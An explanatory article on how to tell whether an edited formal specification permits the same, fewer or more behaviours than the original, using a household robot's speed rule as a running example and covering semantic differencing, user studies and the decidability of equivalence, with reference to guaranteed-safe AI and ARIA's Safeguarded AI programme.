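# Deciding whether two versions of a formal specification mean the same thing

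## What a formal specification permits, and how an edit can change it

A formal specification is a statement, in a language with exact semantics, that separates a system's acceptable behaviours from its unacceptable ones. Engineers write formal specifications for microprocessors, aircraft controllers and cryptographic libraries, usually so they can prove that a design or program satisfies them. An ordinary requirement, such as "the robot should be careful around people", can leave readers to argue over particular cases. A formal specification settles every case that its language can describe, including those its author never thought of.

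Engineers edit specifications to correct mistakes, tidy the wording and adapt old rules to new equipment. After each edit, someone has to decide whether the new version permits the same behaviours as the old one, fewer, more, or just different ones. Two versions are equivalent if they permit exactly the same behaviours.

What counts as a behaviour depends on the language. In TLA+, a language for specifying concurrent systems, a behaviour is a sequence of states. *What TLA+ can and can't check* (Wayne, 2026) gives the example of a traffic light that is green, then yellow, then red. A TLA+ specification can require that something hold in every state from now on (at most one light is green), in the next state, or eventually. In other languages a behaviour might be a single state or an arrangement of objects. *A Manifesto for Semantic Model Differencing* (Maoz, Ringert and Rumpe, 2014) gives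 a definition general enough for all of these. A modelling language consists of a set Syn of well-formed texts, a set Sem of things those texts could describe, and a function sem that assigns to each text a subset of Sem. The meaning of a specification e is the set sem(e), and two specifications e₁ and e₂ mean the same when sem(e₁) = sem(e₂), however different their texts are.

### A robot with a speed limit

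Take a household robot whose state has only two parts: a speed v, which is a whole number from 0 to 10, and a flag called "near", which is true when a person is close by. Eleven speeds and two values of the flag make 22 possible states. The specification is one rule:

*if near, then v ≤ 3*

When nobody is near, the rule doesn't limit the robot's speed, so all 11 speeds pass. When a person is near, only speeds 0, 1, 2 and 3 pass. The rule therefore permits 15 states and forbids the other seven, in which a person is near and the robot moves at 4 or faster.

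Now suppose that one colleague rewrites the rule as "if v > 3, then not near", and another changes ≤ to <.

| Version | Accepted speeds, person near | Accepted speeds, nobody near | Accepted states |
|---|---|---|---|
| if near, then v ≤ 3 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 10 | 15 |
| if v > 3, then not near | 0 to 3 | 0 to 10 | the same 15 |
| if near, then v < 3 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 10 | 14 |

The first edit replaces nearly the whole sentence but doesn't change what the robot may do. The second changes one character and forbids a state the original allowed, in which a person is near and the robot moves at speed 3. The effect grows if a behaviour is a sequence of states and the rule must hold in each of them. The original accepts 15 × 15 = 225 two-state sequences, while the edited rule accepts 14 × 14 = 196. A one-character edit can just as easily make the rule less safe. Changing the 3 to an 8, for example, would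 let the robot pass a person at speed 8.

Most programmers compare versions with a line-by-line "diff", such as the one built into git, the most common system for tracking changes to files. For each of these edits, the diff shows one line removed and one line added. A finer comparison that highlights individual characters is arguably worse for a reviewer in a hurry, because it makes the harmless edit look large and the harmful ones look trivial.

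Larger specifications fail in the same two ways. Maoz and colleagues studied class diagrams, which describe what kinds of object a system contains and how they may relate. In one example, an engineer reorganises a diagram of a company by adding an abstract class "Person" and moving the link to "Address" from employees to persons. The new diagram looks quite different, but their prototype tool found that it allows the same arrangements of objects as the old one, up to a limit on how many objects the tool considered. In another example, engineers correct two mistakes in a diagram, so that no employee can have more than two tasks and managers count as employees. But the new diagram also allows a manager to manage herself, which the old one did not. The engineers should perhaps have checked this with someone who knew the company. An accurate and complete list of the changed elements would not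 have shown that a manager could now manage herself.

A text comparison also treats every reordering as an edit, even one that leaves the meaning unchanged. Lynch (2023) points out in *Structured Version Control for Scientific Models* that one can often rearrange the parts of a scientific model without changing its meaning, much as one can list the stations of a railway network in any order.

### Specifications that govern AI systems

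The problem is more serious when people rely on the specification to protect them from an AI system. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe guaranteed-safe AI, a family of approaches in which an AI system must come with a quantitative safety guarantee. They contrast this with the current practice of testing a system for failures, which can find unsafe behaviour but cannot show that none remains.

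Three components produce the guarantee. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification says which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, ideally with a formal proof and otherwise with a weaker assurance, such as a bound on the probability of failure.

The world model is needed to determine whether the system's outputs cause harm in the world. A rule that nobody gets hurt needs a model of the kitchen, unlike a rule about motor commands, because the same command may be safe on carpet and dangerous on a wet floor with a child running past. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is a household robot whose specification includes moving safely around people and whose world model covers the various layouts of homes and the constraints on the robot itself. The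 speed rule above is a very small piece of such a specification.

In their formal definition, a policy π is the AI system's way of choosing actions from what it has observed and done so far. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a *set* of probability distributions over what happens and what the system observes next. It returns a set because some things, especially human behaviour, are hard to assign a single probability, so the verifier must check the specification against every distribution in the set. The safety specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and world model a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. The system qualifies if the result falls in a permissible range.

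A guaranteed-safe system is permitted to take an action only if the verifier can prove that the action meets the specification in the world model. Safe actions are therefore forbidden if nobody finds a proof for them. A proof is only as reliable as the world model it uses. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model goes wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved to meet its specification over n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in ten thousand and n is a thousand, this lower bound is about 90%.

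An edit can therefore change what the AI system may do without changing the text of the safety rule. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) sets roughly this condition for deployment: for every starting condition C in a family I of plausible ones, the probability that things go unsafely must be at most p per cent. If someone removes wet floors from I, a robot that skids on wet floors can now pass the test. Dalrymple also gives a sample specification, under which the probability that the AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing must stay below 10⁻⁴. Changing 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ allows ten times the risk. Redefining "harmed" might allow even more, without changing the formula. Similarly, suppose a separate file defines "near" in the robot's speed rule as within two metres. If someone shortens that to one metre, the robot may pass a person a metre and a half away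 at full speed, even though the text of the speed rule is the same.

A version of a specification therefore has to include the text of its rules and every definition and assumption the rules depend on.

### Version control for specifications and world models

The question of how to compare such versions came up in Safeguarded AI, a British research programme. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, launched it in 2024 to build and demonstrate guaranteed-safe systems for things like electricity grids and supply chains. Dalrymple, who directed the programme, expected AI models and human experts to propose a steady flow of changes, or "patches", to the specifications and world models. He planned to put all the patches through a version control system and have people audit each one.

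ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a call for research proposals from April 2024, argues that stakeholders should be able to keep adjusting a specification as needs change and surprises arise. It therefore calls for a modelling language that supports "a natural concept of version control", in which a small change to one component requires only incremental changes to the proofs.

Comparing the behaviours that two versions permit shows whether an existing proof still suffices. Suppose there is a proof that a robot keeps to the rule "if near, then v ≤ 3". If an edit leaves the set of permitted behaviours unchanged, the proof also covers the new version. The same holds if the edit makes the rule looser, though a robot later certified under the new rule may do things that the old one forbade. If the edit makes the rule stricter, the old proof no longer suffices. A version control system that tracks only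 which lines have changed cannot distinguish these cases, so its users would need a new proof after each edit or have to rely on somebody's judgement.

A mailing-list exchange in May and June 2024 discussed what such a system should compare. In *version controlling worldmodels in safeguarded AI*, Dougherty (2024) first asked whether existing tools, git for the files and a lockfile for the dependencies, would be enough. A lockfile records the exact version of every direct and indirect dependency of a project. Together, these tools would cover the case of the file that defines "near". They work less well for a world model that uses live data, such as a continuously updated inflation rate, because a saved version of the files does not record which value the model was using at the time. Dougherty also raised a more fundamental worry that world models, and perhaps specifications too, might have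 no "natural notion of diff".

Owen Lynch, a researcher at the Topos Institute, replied that a line-based diff may not be meaningful for a model, and that he wanted to see changes to the model's own structure, such as the creation or deletion of an entity or a law. Dougherty suggested comparing syntax trees. A syntax tree splits a formula into its parts, so "if near, then v ≤ 3" becomes an "if-then" with "near" on one branch and "v ≤ 3" on the other. Dougherty soon found that programmers had already written several tools for comparing such trees.

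Comparing trees is better than comparing text because it ignores spacing and line breaks and shows a reviewer which part of which rule has changed. But in the robot example, the tree for "if v > 3, then not near" has different parts on both branches, so the comparison still reports a substantial change even though the meaning is the same. Changing ≤ to < alters only one node, although it does change the meaning.

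David Dalrymple extended the idea in the same exchange. He proposed storing models in a database-like structure and tagging each item with the versions in which it occurs. The difference between two versions would then consist of what they share, what the edit deleted and what it added, plus notes on the intended rewrite. He conceded that this is "still syntactic in some deeper way". He pointed to e-graphs as a way to group expressions by meaning. An e-graph is a data structure that stores many expressions compactly and records which of them are equal. He did not expect his own programme to need such clever merging. Lynch was more worried about version control generally, and thought that failing to get its theory right by the second or third prototype would weigh down the whole programme.

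The Topos Institute, which builds software for scientific modelling, has worked on structural comparison. Its *Declarative Models and Collaborative Modeling* (2024) calls it a "non-starter" to keep a diagram editor's raw output in git, since anyone resolving a conflict between two versions would need to know the editor's internals intimately. Its *Structure-aware version control via observational bridge types* (2024) proposes to derive what a diff should be from the type of the data, working through its structure piece by piece. This gives a principled account of what has changed in a model as written, but whether the change affects what the model permits is a separate question.

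ARIA's programme has since changed direction. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025) explains that frontier AI had improved faster than expected, so the programme no longer needed to develop its own specialised AI systems and could put more into tools for modelling and proof. It now concentrates first on cybersecurity.

Version control remained after the change, and the case for it has, if anything, become stronger. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, Ammann observes that as proof search scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Proofs have become much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude formally proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, work that used to take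 experts years. When a machine can find the proof and a small, trusted program can check it, any remaining mistake is most likely to be in the statement someone chose to prove.

Ammann also asks that merges, which combine edits that different people or AI agents have made separately, operate on structured objects instead of text, and that a conflict identify the constraint that the edits violate. For example, the robot's specification might contain the old rule, "if near, then v ≤ 3", in one file and a general limit, "v ≤ 3", in another. Together they accept eight states. One editor notices that the general limit makes the old rule redundant and deletes the old rule, which leaves the same eight states. Another editor wants the robot to move faster in empty rooms and deletes the general limit, relying on the old rule to protect people, which gives the earlier 15 states. Each edit is reasonable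 on its own. Git will merge them without reporting a conflict, because they touch different files, and the merged specification will have no rules left. It will accept all 22 states, including the one in which the robot passes a person at speed 10. Storing the rules as structured objects would not prevent this by itself, because deleting two separate objects does not create a conflict either, so the merge process also has to compare what the versions permit.

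## Choosing what counts as the same meaning

To check an edit, a reviewer first has to choose which relation should hold between the two versions. The most demanding choice is equivalence, sem(old) = sem(new). Often a one-way relation is enough. The new version refines the old one if sem(new) ⊆ sem(old), meaning that the old version permits everything the new one does. Drave, Kautz and colleagues (2020) explain in *Pre-Study on the Usefulness of Difference Operators for Modeling Languages* that refinement is useful because if every behaviour a model permits meets some requirement, so does every behaviour permitted by a refinement of it.

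### The four outcomes

Two versions are equivalent exactly when each refines the other. A full comparison therefore needs two checks, one for behaviours that only the old version permits and one for behaviours that only the new version permits. The household robot's rule, "if near, then v ≤ 3", can illustrate all four possible results of these two checks.

| New version | States only the old rule permits | States only the new rule permits | Outcome |
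|---|---|---|---|
| if v > 3, then not near | 0 | 0 | equivalent |
| if near, then v < 3 | 1 | 0 | stricter |
| if near, then v ≤ 3, unless override | 0 | 7 | looser |
| if near, v ≤ 5; otherwise v ≤ 8 | 2 | 2 | incomparable |

The third edit adds a flag, "override", which doubles the number of possible states to 44. The old rule doesn't depend on the flag, so it now accepts 30 states: its original 15 with the override on and the same 15 with it off. The new rule accepts 37 states: the same 15 with the override off and all 22 with it on.

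The last edit is the easiest to miss because comparing the total number of accepted states doesn't reveal it. The new rule permits six speeds near people and nine elsewhere, so it accepts 15 states, just as the old rule did. But the robot may no longer move at 9 or 10 in an empty room, and it may now pass a person at 4 or 5.

A similarity score does a little better. The Jaccard index, a standard measure of the overlap between two sets, divides the number of behaviours that both versions permit by the number that at least one permits. The swap scores 13/17, or about 0.76, so the score shows that something changed, but it doesn't show the direction of a change. Tightening the robot's limit near people from 3 to 2 scores 14/15 and loosening it to 4 scores 15/16, so loosening, the dangerous edit, looks like the smaller change.

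Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, checked both directions for 546 pairs of Amazon cloud access policies, which state who may do what with which files. Each pair consisted of an original policy and an altered copy. The copy was looser in 302 pairs, stricter in 48, incomparable in 44 and equivalent in 126. The solver ran out of time on the other 26, so in practice "unknown" is a fifth outcome. Because the alterations were artificial, these proportions are a poor guide to the edits people make.

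A stricter version is not always better. A specification whose rules contradict each other permits nothing, and since the empty set is a subset of every set, it refines every other specification. In Vatsa and colleagues' collection, 41 of the 587 policies allowed no requests. A team that automatically approved every refinement would also approve an edit that made the robot's rules impossible to satisfy.

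### Choices that change the answer

The same two texts can be equivalent on one reading and different on another. In the simplest case, the answer depends on the domain of the data. "v ≤ 3" and "v < 4" are equivalent if speeds are whole numbers, but if speeds are real numbers, the second rule also permits speeds between 3 and 4, such as 3.5. The right domain isn't always obvious. A robot's speedometer might report whole numbers while its wheels turn at any speed in between. A comparison over whole numbers would then show the two rules to be equivalent, even though replacing the first with the second could let the robot pass people faster than before.

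Background assumptions matter in a similar way. If A is the set of behaviours that satisfy the assumptions, the comparison is between sem(old) ∩ A and sem(new) ∩ A. Suppose the robot works on a hospital ward where somebody is always near. Then "if near, then v ≤ 3" and "v ≤ 3" permit the same four states. Without the assumption, the first permits 15 states and the second eight. Adding an assumption can make different versions equivalent, but it can't make equivalent versions different. An assumption that is false, or that holds only in the daytime, can therefore hide real differences. If the assumptions contradict each other, A is empty and all versions are equivalent. A world model is a much larger assumption of this kind.

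Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Symbolic Synthesis of Distinguishing Test Batches for Specification Narrowing*, give an example from a formal model of a university. GPT-5.2 returned nine formal versions of the requirement "a professor cannot teach colleagues", and six of them were non-equivalent under the facts stated in the university model. In one of the six, colleagues are all the people who share a project with the professor, and in another they are only the professors who do. These two versions would be equivalent if the university model also stated that only professors work on projects.

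A comparison also needs a shared vocabulary. Suppose an engineer renames the robot's flag from "near" to "close" and changes nothing else. A program that treats these as two unrelated flags must consider 44 states. Each version accepts 30 of them, including seven that the other forbids, so the program reports that the versions are incomparable.

Gheyi, Massoni and Borba (2004), in *An Abstract Equivalence Notion for Object Models*, deal with this by making equivalence depend on two further choices. The *alphabet* is the set of names that matter for the comparison. The *view* defines any name that one model lacks in terms of names that it has. Two models are equivalent if every arrangement of objects that one allows has a counterpart in the other, with the same values for every name in the alphabet. (Gheyi and colleagues use "refines" in the opposite direction from Drave and colleagues, so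 that the refining model is the one that allows at least as much. It's worth looking up which sense a tool uses.)

In one example, one model of a banking system links each bank directly to its accounts. The other links each bank to a collection, which contains the accounts. If the alphabet holds only "Bank" and "Account", the models are equivalent. If it also holds "accounts", the name of the direct link, the second model needs a view that defines it. The models are equivalent if the view defines "accounts" as the accounts in the bank's collection, but not if it pairs every bank with every account. If the alphabet includes the link from a bank to its collection, the models can't be compared, because nothing in the first model can express that link.

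The view therefore needs as much scrutiny as the rules. Suppose a new version of the robot's rule replaces the flag with a distance d in metres and reads "if d < 2, then v ≤ 3". The versions are equivalent if "near" used to mean d < 2. But if it meant d < 3, the edit has loosened the rule, and a view that wrongly defines "near" as d < 2 will hide the change. A small alphabet carries a similar risk. Gheyi and colleagues proved that equivalent models remain equivalent when the alphabet shrinks, provided the view still fits it. This saves work during a long series of edits, but leaving out a name can only make two models look more alike.

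When an edit introduces something the old version doesn't mention, someone has to decide what the old version permits about it. The count of 30 states for the old speed rule assumes an *open-world* reading, in which a specification permits whatever it doesn't forbid, including any setting of the override. On a *closed-world* reading, a specification permits only the kinds of thing it mentions. The old rule then permits only states without an override flag and the new rule permits only states with one, so the versions are incomparable.

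*Open-World Loose Semantics of Class Diagrams as Basis for Semantic Differences* (Nachmann, Rumpe and colleagues, 2022) shows the same effect in a diagram of professors, lectures and students. An engineer adds a class "Room" and requires every lecture to have at least one room. On the closed-world reading, the two diagrams are incomparable, because only the old one allows a lecture without a room and only the new one allows rooms. On the open-world reading, the new diagram refines the old one, because it only adds a requirement.

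Another of their pairs yields three different answers. The first diagram has researchers who work on tasks. The second adds an abstract class "Employee", makes researchers a kind of employee and attaches the tasks to employees instead. On a closed-world reading, the diagrams are equivalent if each object belongs to a single class, and incomparable if a researcher also counts as an employee. On an open-world reading, the diagram with "Employee" is a strict refinement of the other. This edit is nearly the same as adding the abstract class "Person", which Maoz and colleagues found harmless, so their verdict also depended on how they defined an object.

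Nachmann and colleagues consider open-world readings useful early in development, when diagrams leave a lot out. A closed-world reading is probably safer for a robot already in service. If an edit gives the robot an arm, the closed-world comparison will report every use of the arm as newly permitted, while the open-world comparison will treat the arm as already permitted before the edit.

Engineers may also want to ignore some differences. *An Interim Summary on Semantic Model Differencing* (Maoz, Ringert and Rumpe, 2014) gives the example of comparing class diagrams without their attributes, the data fields inside each class. If this cruder comparison finds a difference, the full diagrams differ too, but if it finds none, the engineer still has to compare them with the attributes included. Systems that act over time bring further choices, such as whether two systems need only produce the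 same sequences or must also offer the same options at every step.

### Semantic differencing

Once the relation is fixed, a one-word verdict such as "looser" still gives a reviewer little to work with. Maoz and colleagues proposed *semantic differencing*, which computes the behaviours on which two versions disagree. Their operator takes two specifications and returns everything that the first permits and the second forbids:

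diff(e₁, e₂) = { s ∈ Sem : s ∈ sem(e₁) and s ∉ sem(e₂) }

Each member of this set is a witness. The order of the two inputs matters: diff(old, new) contains what the edit removed, and diff(new, old) contains what it added. If both sets are empty, the versions are equivalent. Which sets are empty also determines the other three outcomes. Maoz and colleagues built a command that prints the outcome as one of four symbols. They suggested adding it to a version control system's history view, so that a developer could see at a glance which past edits had changed a model's meaning.

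A reviewer can check a witness without trusting the tool that found it. One witness for the override edit is the state in which a person is near, the override is on and v = 10. Substituting these values into the two rules confirms that the old rule forbids this state and the new one permits it. People who can't read formulas can also judge the witness, by considering whether the robot should be able to pass somebody at full speed when the override is on.

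Witnesses can reveal repairs as well as mistakes. Maoz and colleagues illustrate this with a company's hiring procedure. The second version gave every new employee a key card to enter the building, but it let some employees join a project before they had one. The third version fixed this. The tool found that it was a refinement of the second, and one witness was the sequence in which an employee joined a project before getting a card. The fourth version was meant to change the procedure only for external employees, although the edit moved a junction in the diagram that internal employees also passed through. The tool found a single sequence that the edit had removed, and it involved an external employee.

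A witness doesn't show which part of the edit caused it. One remedy that Drave and colleagues describe is to search for the shortest series of changes that would turn the new version into a refinement of the old one. For "if near, v ≤ 5; otherwise v ≤ 8", changing the 5 back to a 3 is enough, which suggests that the 5 is why the robot can now go faster near people. The tool in *Semantic Analysis of Domain Model Evolution in Model Driven Software Development* also traces each difference in meaning to the edits responsible.

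### Choosing a few witnesses from many

Many edits have more witnesses than anyone could read. With real-valued speeds, even the change from "v ≤ 3" to "v < 4" has infinitely many. In *Summarizing Semantic Model Differences* (2014), Maoz, Ringert and Rumpe sorted witnesses into groups and showed one from each. For class diagrams, they grouped witnesses that contain the same kinds of object. For workflows, they tried two methods, grouping sequences that have the same actions in the same order, or the same actions in any order. When they compared two ticket-booking workflows, the first method reduced 72 witnesses to six and the second to one.

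The tool for class diagrams can sort witnesses into classes without first listing them all. Each time it finds a witness, it adds a constraint that rules out the rest of that witness's class and searches again, until it finds no more within a fixed limit on size. In one example it found three classes with four searches.

The drawback is that the grouping determines what a reviewer never sees. The override edit has seven witnesses, at speeds 4 to 10. If they all fall into one class and the tool happens to show speed 4, the reviewer may not realise that speed 10 is now possible too. Maoz and colleagues suggest choosing the smallest witness in each class, which they expect to be easier to understand. For a speed limit, however, the reviewer needs to see the fastest witness.

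Another option is to describe the whole difference at once. Maoz and colleagues decided against this because they expected engineers to prefer concrete examples, but newer tools use such descriptions as a starting point. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) compares several candidate formulas about sequences of events. For each candidate, it builds two finite-state machines. One accepts the sequences that only that candidate permits, and the other accepts those it forbids but at least one other candidate permits. It then generates example sequences from both machines.

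PolicySummarizer, a tool by Vatsa and colleagues, computes an exact pattern for the file paths on which two access policies differ. These patterns can be unreadable (one short policy produced a pattern of more than 4,000 characters), so a language model writes a shorter version. The tool then counts the paths, up to a fixed length, that both patterns match. For newly permitted requests, the short pattern matched the exact one in 298 of 340 cases, but in 25 the two had almost no paths in common. The count is essential for catching such failures, and when the overlap falls below a threshold set by the user, the tool shows the exact pattern instead. Vatsa and colleagues recommend requiring a perfect match for high-assurance reviews.

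Sometimes there are more than two versions, for instance when several people formalise the same requirement. Cunha and Macedo look for the smallest set of test cases such that every pair of versions disagrees on at least one. An expert then marks each case as acceptable or not, and at most one version fits all the answers. Since k yes-or-no answers have at most 2ᵏ patterns, separating N versions takes at least log₂ N cases, rounded up. It never takes more than N − 1, because each well-chosen case splits at least one group of versions that earlier cases had not separated. Their six readings of the rule about professors and colleagues needed three cases. In their experiments, however, the answers came from one of the candidate versions instead of an expert, so the results don't show how reliably people judge such cases.

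### User studies

The few studies with human participants have had mixed results. Drave and colleagues gave 18 software engineers and students at RWTH Aachen University a 34-page paper questionnaire with examples in four modelling languages. For each language, more than 90% of those who answered rated a plain list of textual or graphical changes as good or very good for understanding the difference. For witnesses, the figure ranged from 28% to 65% across the four languages. Summarised witnesses did no better, at 28% to 53%. When witnesses were combined with the changes that would repair the model, the range rose to 50% to 76%.

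This was the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They caution that the sample was too small for statistically meaningful results, that most participants had five years' modelling experience or less, and that the example models were small. In a small diagram, a reader can work out the effect of a change unaided. The questionnaire also recorded opinions and didn't test whether participants understood the differences correctly.

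Vatsa and colleagues tested this with 41 graduate students and software engineers. Participants compared two access policies that looked different but were equivalent, and listed any file paths that had become accessible or inaccessible. The correct answer to both questions was none. With only the raw policies, 18 participants were right about added paths and 16 about removed ones. With PolicySummarizer, 39 and 38 were right. Everyone saw the raw policies before using the tool, so practice may account for part of the gain. Vatsa and colleagues estimate that practice alone would have brought the scores to about 29. A more serious limitation is that the task measured only whether people reported changes that weren't there. The result is good evidence that such a tool prevents false alarms, but not that it helps reviewers notice when a policy really has become more permissive.

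Showing the smallest witness worked poorly in a related experiment. In *User Studies of Principled Model Finder Output*, Danas, Nelson and colleagues asked students to correct a specification for reclaiming computer memory, which failed whenever memory cells referred to one another in a loop. The tool showed 35 students only minimal counterexamples and 25 only maximal ones. Many found this frustrating and switched back to the ordinary output, 28 from the first group and ten from the second. Of the seven left in the first group, three banned all loops, which was the correct fix, and three banned only cells that referred to themselves, the kind of loop that the minimal examples emphasised. Only two of the 15 left in the second group found the correct fix. Too few people remained for a meaningful comparison between the groups, but the number who switched back is a reason not to assume that the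 smallest example is the clearest.

Explaining examples may matter as much as selecting them. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023), a study at Bosch, 11 of 13 participants thought that counterexamples with an explanation were definitely or probably easier to understand than a verification tool's raw output. In *Applying Cognitive Principles* (2022), Dyer, Nelson and colleagues found that showing examples that break the rules alongside those that satisfy them helps in some settings. The benefit of showing several examples at once was less clear. A reviewer who learns that the robot may now pass people at speed 5 might also want to see that speed 6 is still forbidden.

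## Finding out whether the question can be decided

The household robot has 22 states, so a program can decide whether two rules are equivalent by trying every state. This doesn't work if a rule mentions a number without an upper limit or a behaviour that goes on forever, because there are infinitely many cases to try. In some languages a program can still decide equivalence by reasoning about all the cases at once, but in others no program can decide it for every pair of versions.

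A question is *decidable* if some algorithm stops with the right answer for every input, and *undecidable* if no such algorithm exists. Calling a question undecidable means that someone has proved this, not just that nobody has found an algorithm yet.

### From the halting problem to equivalence

Alan Turing gave one of the first examples of an undecidable problem in 1936. The halting problem asks whether a program will ever stop when it runs on a particular input. If a program H could always determine this correctly, someone could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program stops on its own text. D then does the opposite, looping forever if H outputs "stops" and stopping if H outputs "runs forever". When D runs on its own text, H's output about D is therefore wrong, so an H that is always correct can't exist.

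An algorithm for program equivalence would also solve the halting problem. For any program P and its input, we can write two programs, A and B, that both receive a whole number t. A runs P for t steps and prints "yes" if P has stopped by then and "no" if it hasn't. B always prints "no". A and B are equivalent exactly if P never stops.

The same trick works on the robot's speed rule. Add to the state a whole number t, the number of seconds since the robot started, and compare two versions:

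*if near, then v ≤ 3*

*if near, then v ≤ 3, unless P stops within t steps*

You can easily check whether the new rule permits a particular state by running P for t steps. But the two rules are equivalent only if P never stops. If P stops after a billion steps, the new rule will let the robot pass people at speed 10 once the robot has been running for about 32 years.

The exception doesn't have to mention a program. Adding "unless 2t + 4 is not the sum of two primes" leaves the rule's meaning unchanged if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so a general equivalence checker would also have to settle conjectures of this kind.

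Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in his 1951 dissertation. Rice's theorem is that any property of what a program does, as opposed to how its text looks, is undecidable unless all programs have it or none do. "Does the same as the old version" is one of these undecidable properties, whatever the old version is, so designing a checker for one particular old version doesn't make the question decidable.

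### Confirming one answer but not the other

Even when a question is undecidable, a program may be able to confirm one of the two answers. For programs A and B above, a search through t = 0, 1, 2 and so on will find a difference if there is one. If there is none, the search runs forever without ever establishing that the programs are equivalent. A question is *semi-decidable* if some program can confirm every "yes", though it may run forever when the answer is "no".

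If one program could confirm every equivalence and another could confirm every difference, a user could decide the question by running both until one finished. So if equivalence is undecidable in a specification language, at least one of these programs cannot exist.

In first-order logic, a program can confirm every equivalence but not every difference. First-order formulas describe objects and the relations between them, using "for every" and "there is". Two versions are equivalent exactly if the formula "old if and only if new" is true in all possible arrangements of objects. Kurt Gödel proved that every first-order formula that is true in all arrangements has a proof, so a program that lists all possible proofs will eventually confirm any equivalence. Alonzo Church and Turing proved in 1936 that the question is nevertheless undecidable, so no program can confirm every difference. Equality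 saturation, a method of proving equivalence by rewriting, has a similar weakness, since it may never finish on versions that differ.

Some differences can be hard to confirm because they appear only in infinite arrangements. Suppose a specification states that every task has a later task, that no task is later than itself, and that if b is later than a and c is later than b, then c is later than a. No finite list of tasks satisfies all three rules, because the last task would need a later one. If an editor adds "every task is urgent", the two versions differ, but every arrangement that satisfies one version and not the other contains infinitely many tasks. A program that tries finite arrangements one at a time will therefore never find one.

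If only finite arrangements count as behaviours, these versions are equivalent, because both permit nothing. This restriction also reverses which answer a program can always confirm. A program can find any difference by trying all arrangements of one object, then two, then three, and so on, but Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can confirm every equivalence. For any machine, one can write a formula whose finite arrangements are the complete records of a run that stops. The formula is equivalent to a contradiction exactly when the machine never stops.

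A home contains finitely many people and rooms, so the finite reading usually suits a specification like the robot's better. Under that reading, though, proof search no longer finds every equivalence.

### Costs in common languages

Many specification languages avoid these problems because they can express less. The table gives the worst-case complexity of deciding equivalence in some common ones. A *quantifier* is a phrase such as "for every number" or "there is a number".

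| Language | Decidable? | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic (yes-or-no flags joined by "and", "or", "not") | yes | coNP-complete |
| Linear integer arithmetic, no quantifiers | yes | coNP-complete |
| Linear integer arithmetic with quantifiers | yes | at least doubly exponential time |
| Nonlinear integer arithmetic | no | without quantifiers, a search finds every difference |
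| Real arithmetic with + and × | yes | polynomial space without quantifiers; doubly exponential time with them |
| Finite automata | yes | polynomial time if deterministic; otherwise PSPACE-complete |
| Linear temporal logic ("always", "next", "eventually") | yes | PSPACE-complete |
| Finite transition systems | yes | bisimulation: polynomial time, by repeatedly splitting groups of states; traces: PSPACE-complete |

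"Polynomial time" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. For a coNP-complete comparison, a program can check a witness in polynomial time, but no known method finds one or rules one out in polynomial time for every pair. PSPACE-complete comparisons are at least as hard. They need only a polynomial amount of memory, but the known methods take exponential time. Doubly exponential time grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is about four billion steps for n = 5 and a 309-digit number of steps for n = 10.

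"Linear" means that a rule may add variables and multiply them by constants, but not by each other. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that linear integer arithmetic is decidable. Multiplying variables together makes it undecidable, as Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 when he completed the solution of Hilbert's tenth problem. No algorithm can take any polynomial equation, such as x³ + y³ = z² + 7, and determine whether it has a solution in whole numbers. Adding "unless x³ + y³ = z² + 7" to the robot's rule changes its meaning if and only if the equation has a solution.

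The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results by an unreleased OpenAI model, includes a proof that the problem remains undecidable even when the equation is promised to have at most one solution. So no algorithm can decide whether two versions of a rule are equivalent, even when they are known to disagree on at most one state.

The same formulas become decidable if the variables are real numbers. Alfred Tarski found a method for deciding them, but it was far too slow to use. Later methods are faster. If each version contains one "there is a number such that", the question of whether the new version permits something the old one forbids becomes a formula of the form "there are numbers such that, for all numbers, ...". The *OpenAI Math Collection* also lists a result that places such formulas in the counting hierarchy, a family of problems that can be solved in polynomial space.

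The largest recent change concerns propositional logic. Two propositional rules differ exactly when the formula "one holds and the other doesn't" is satisfiable, meaning that some setting of the flags makes it true. Researchers had long assumed the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that the standard form of this problem, 3-SAT, takes time at least 2ᶜⁿ for n flags and some constant c > 0. In October 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic released proofs that the hypothesis is false. The blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives OpenAI's time bound as a polynomial factor times 2 to a power proportional to n·log log n / √(log n). This exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. The algorithm also counts solutions, so for two versions it would count the settings on which they disagree. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook,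 2026) reported a simpler proof.

The claimed refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) won't speed up equivalence checks. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the original paper's settings that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. The result does remove one reason for thinking that better methods can't exist, because many proofs that a problem can't be solved quickly relied on the hypothesis.

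### Petri nets and short descriptions

A comparison of specifications for guaranteed-safe AI also has to cover their world models. In ARIA's 2024 call for proposals, Dalrymple listed systems that the programme's language might represent, including Petri nets, several kinds of Markov process and hybrid systems. He wanted users to be able to state and verify that one model simulates another exactly (including bisimulation, in which each can match every step of the other), that one model's behaviours are contained in another's, and that one model approximates another within a bounded distance. He also wrote that the programme was "more concerned with description length than computational complexity".

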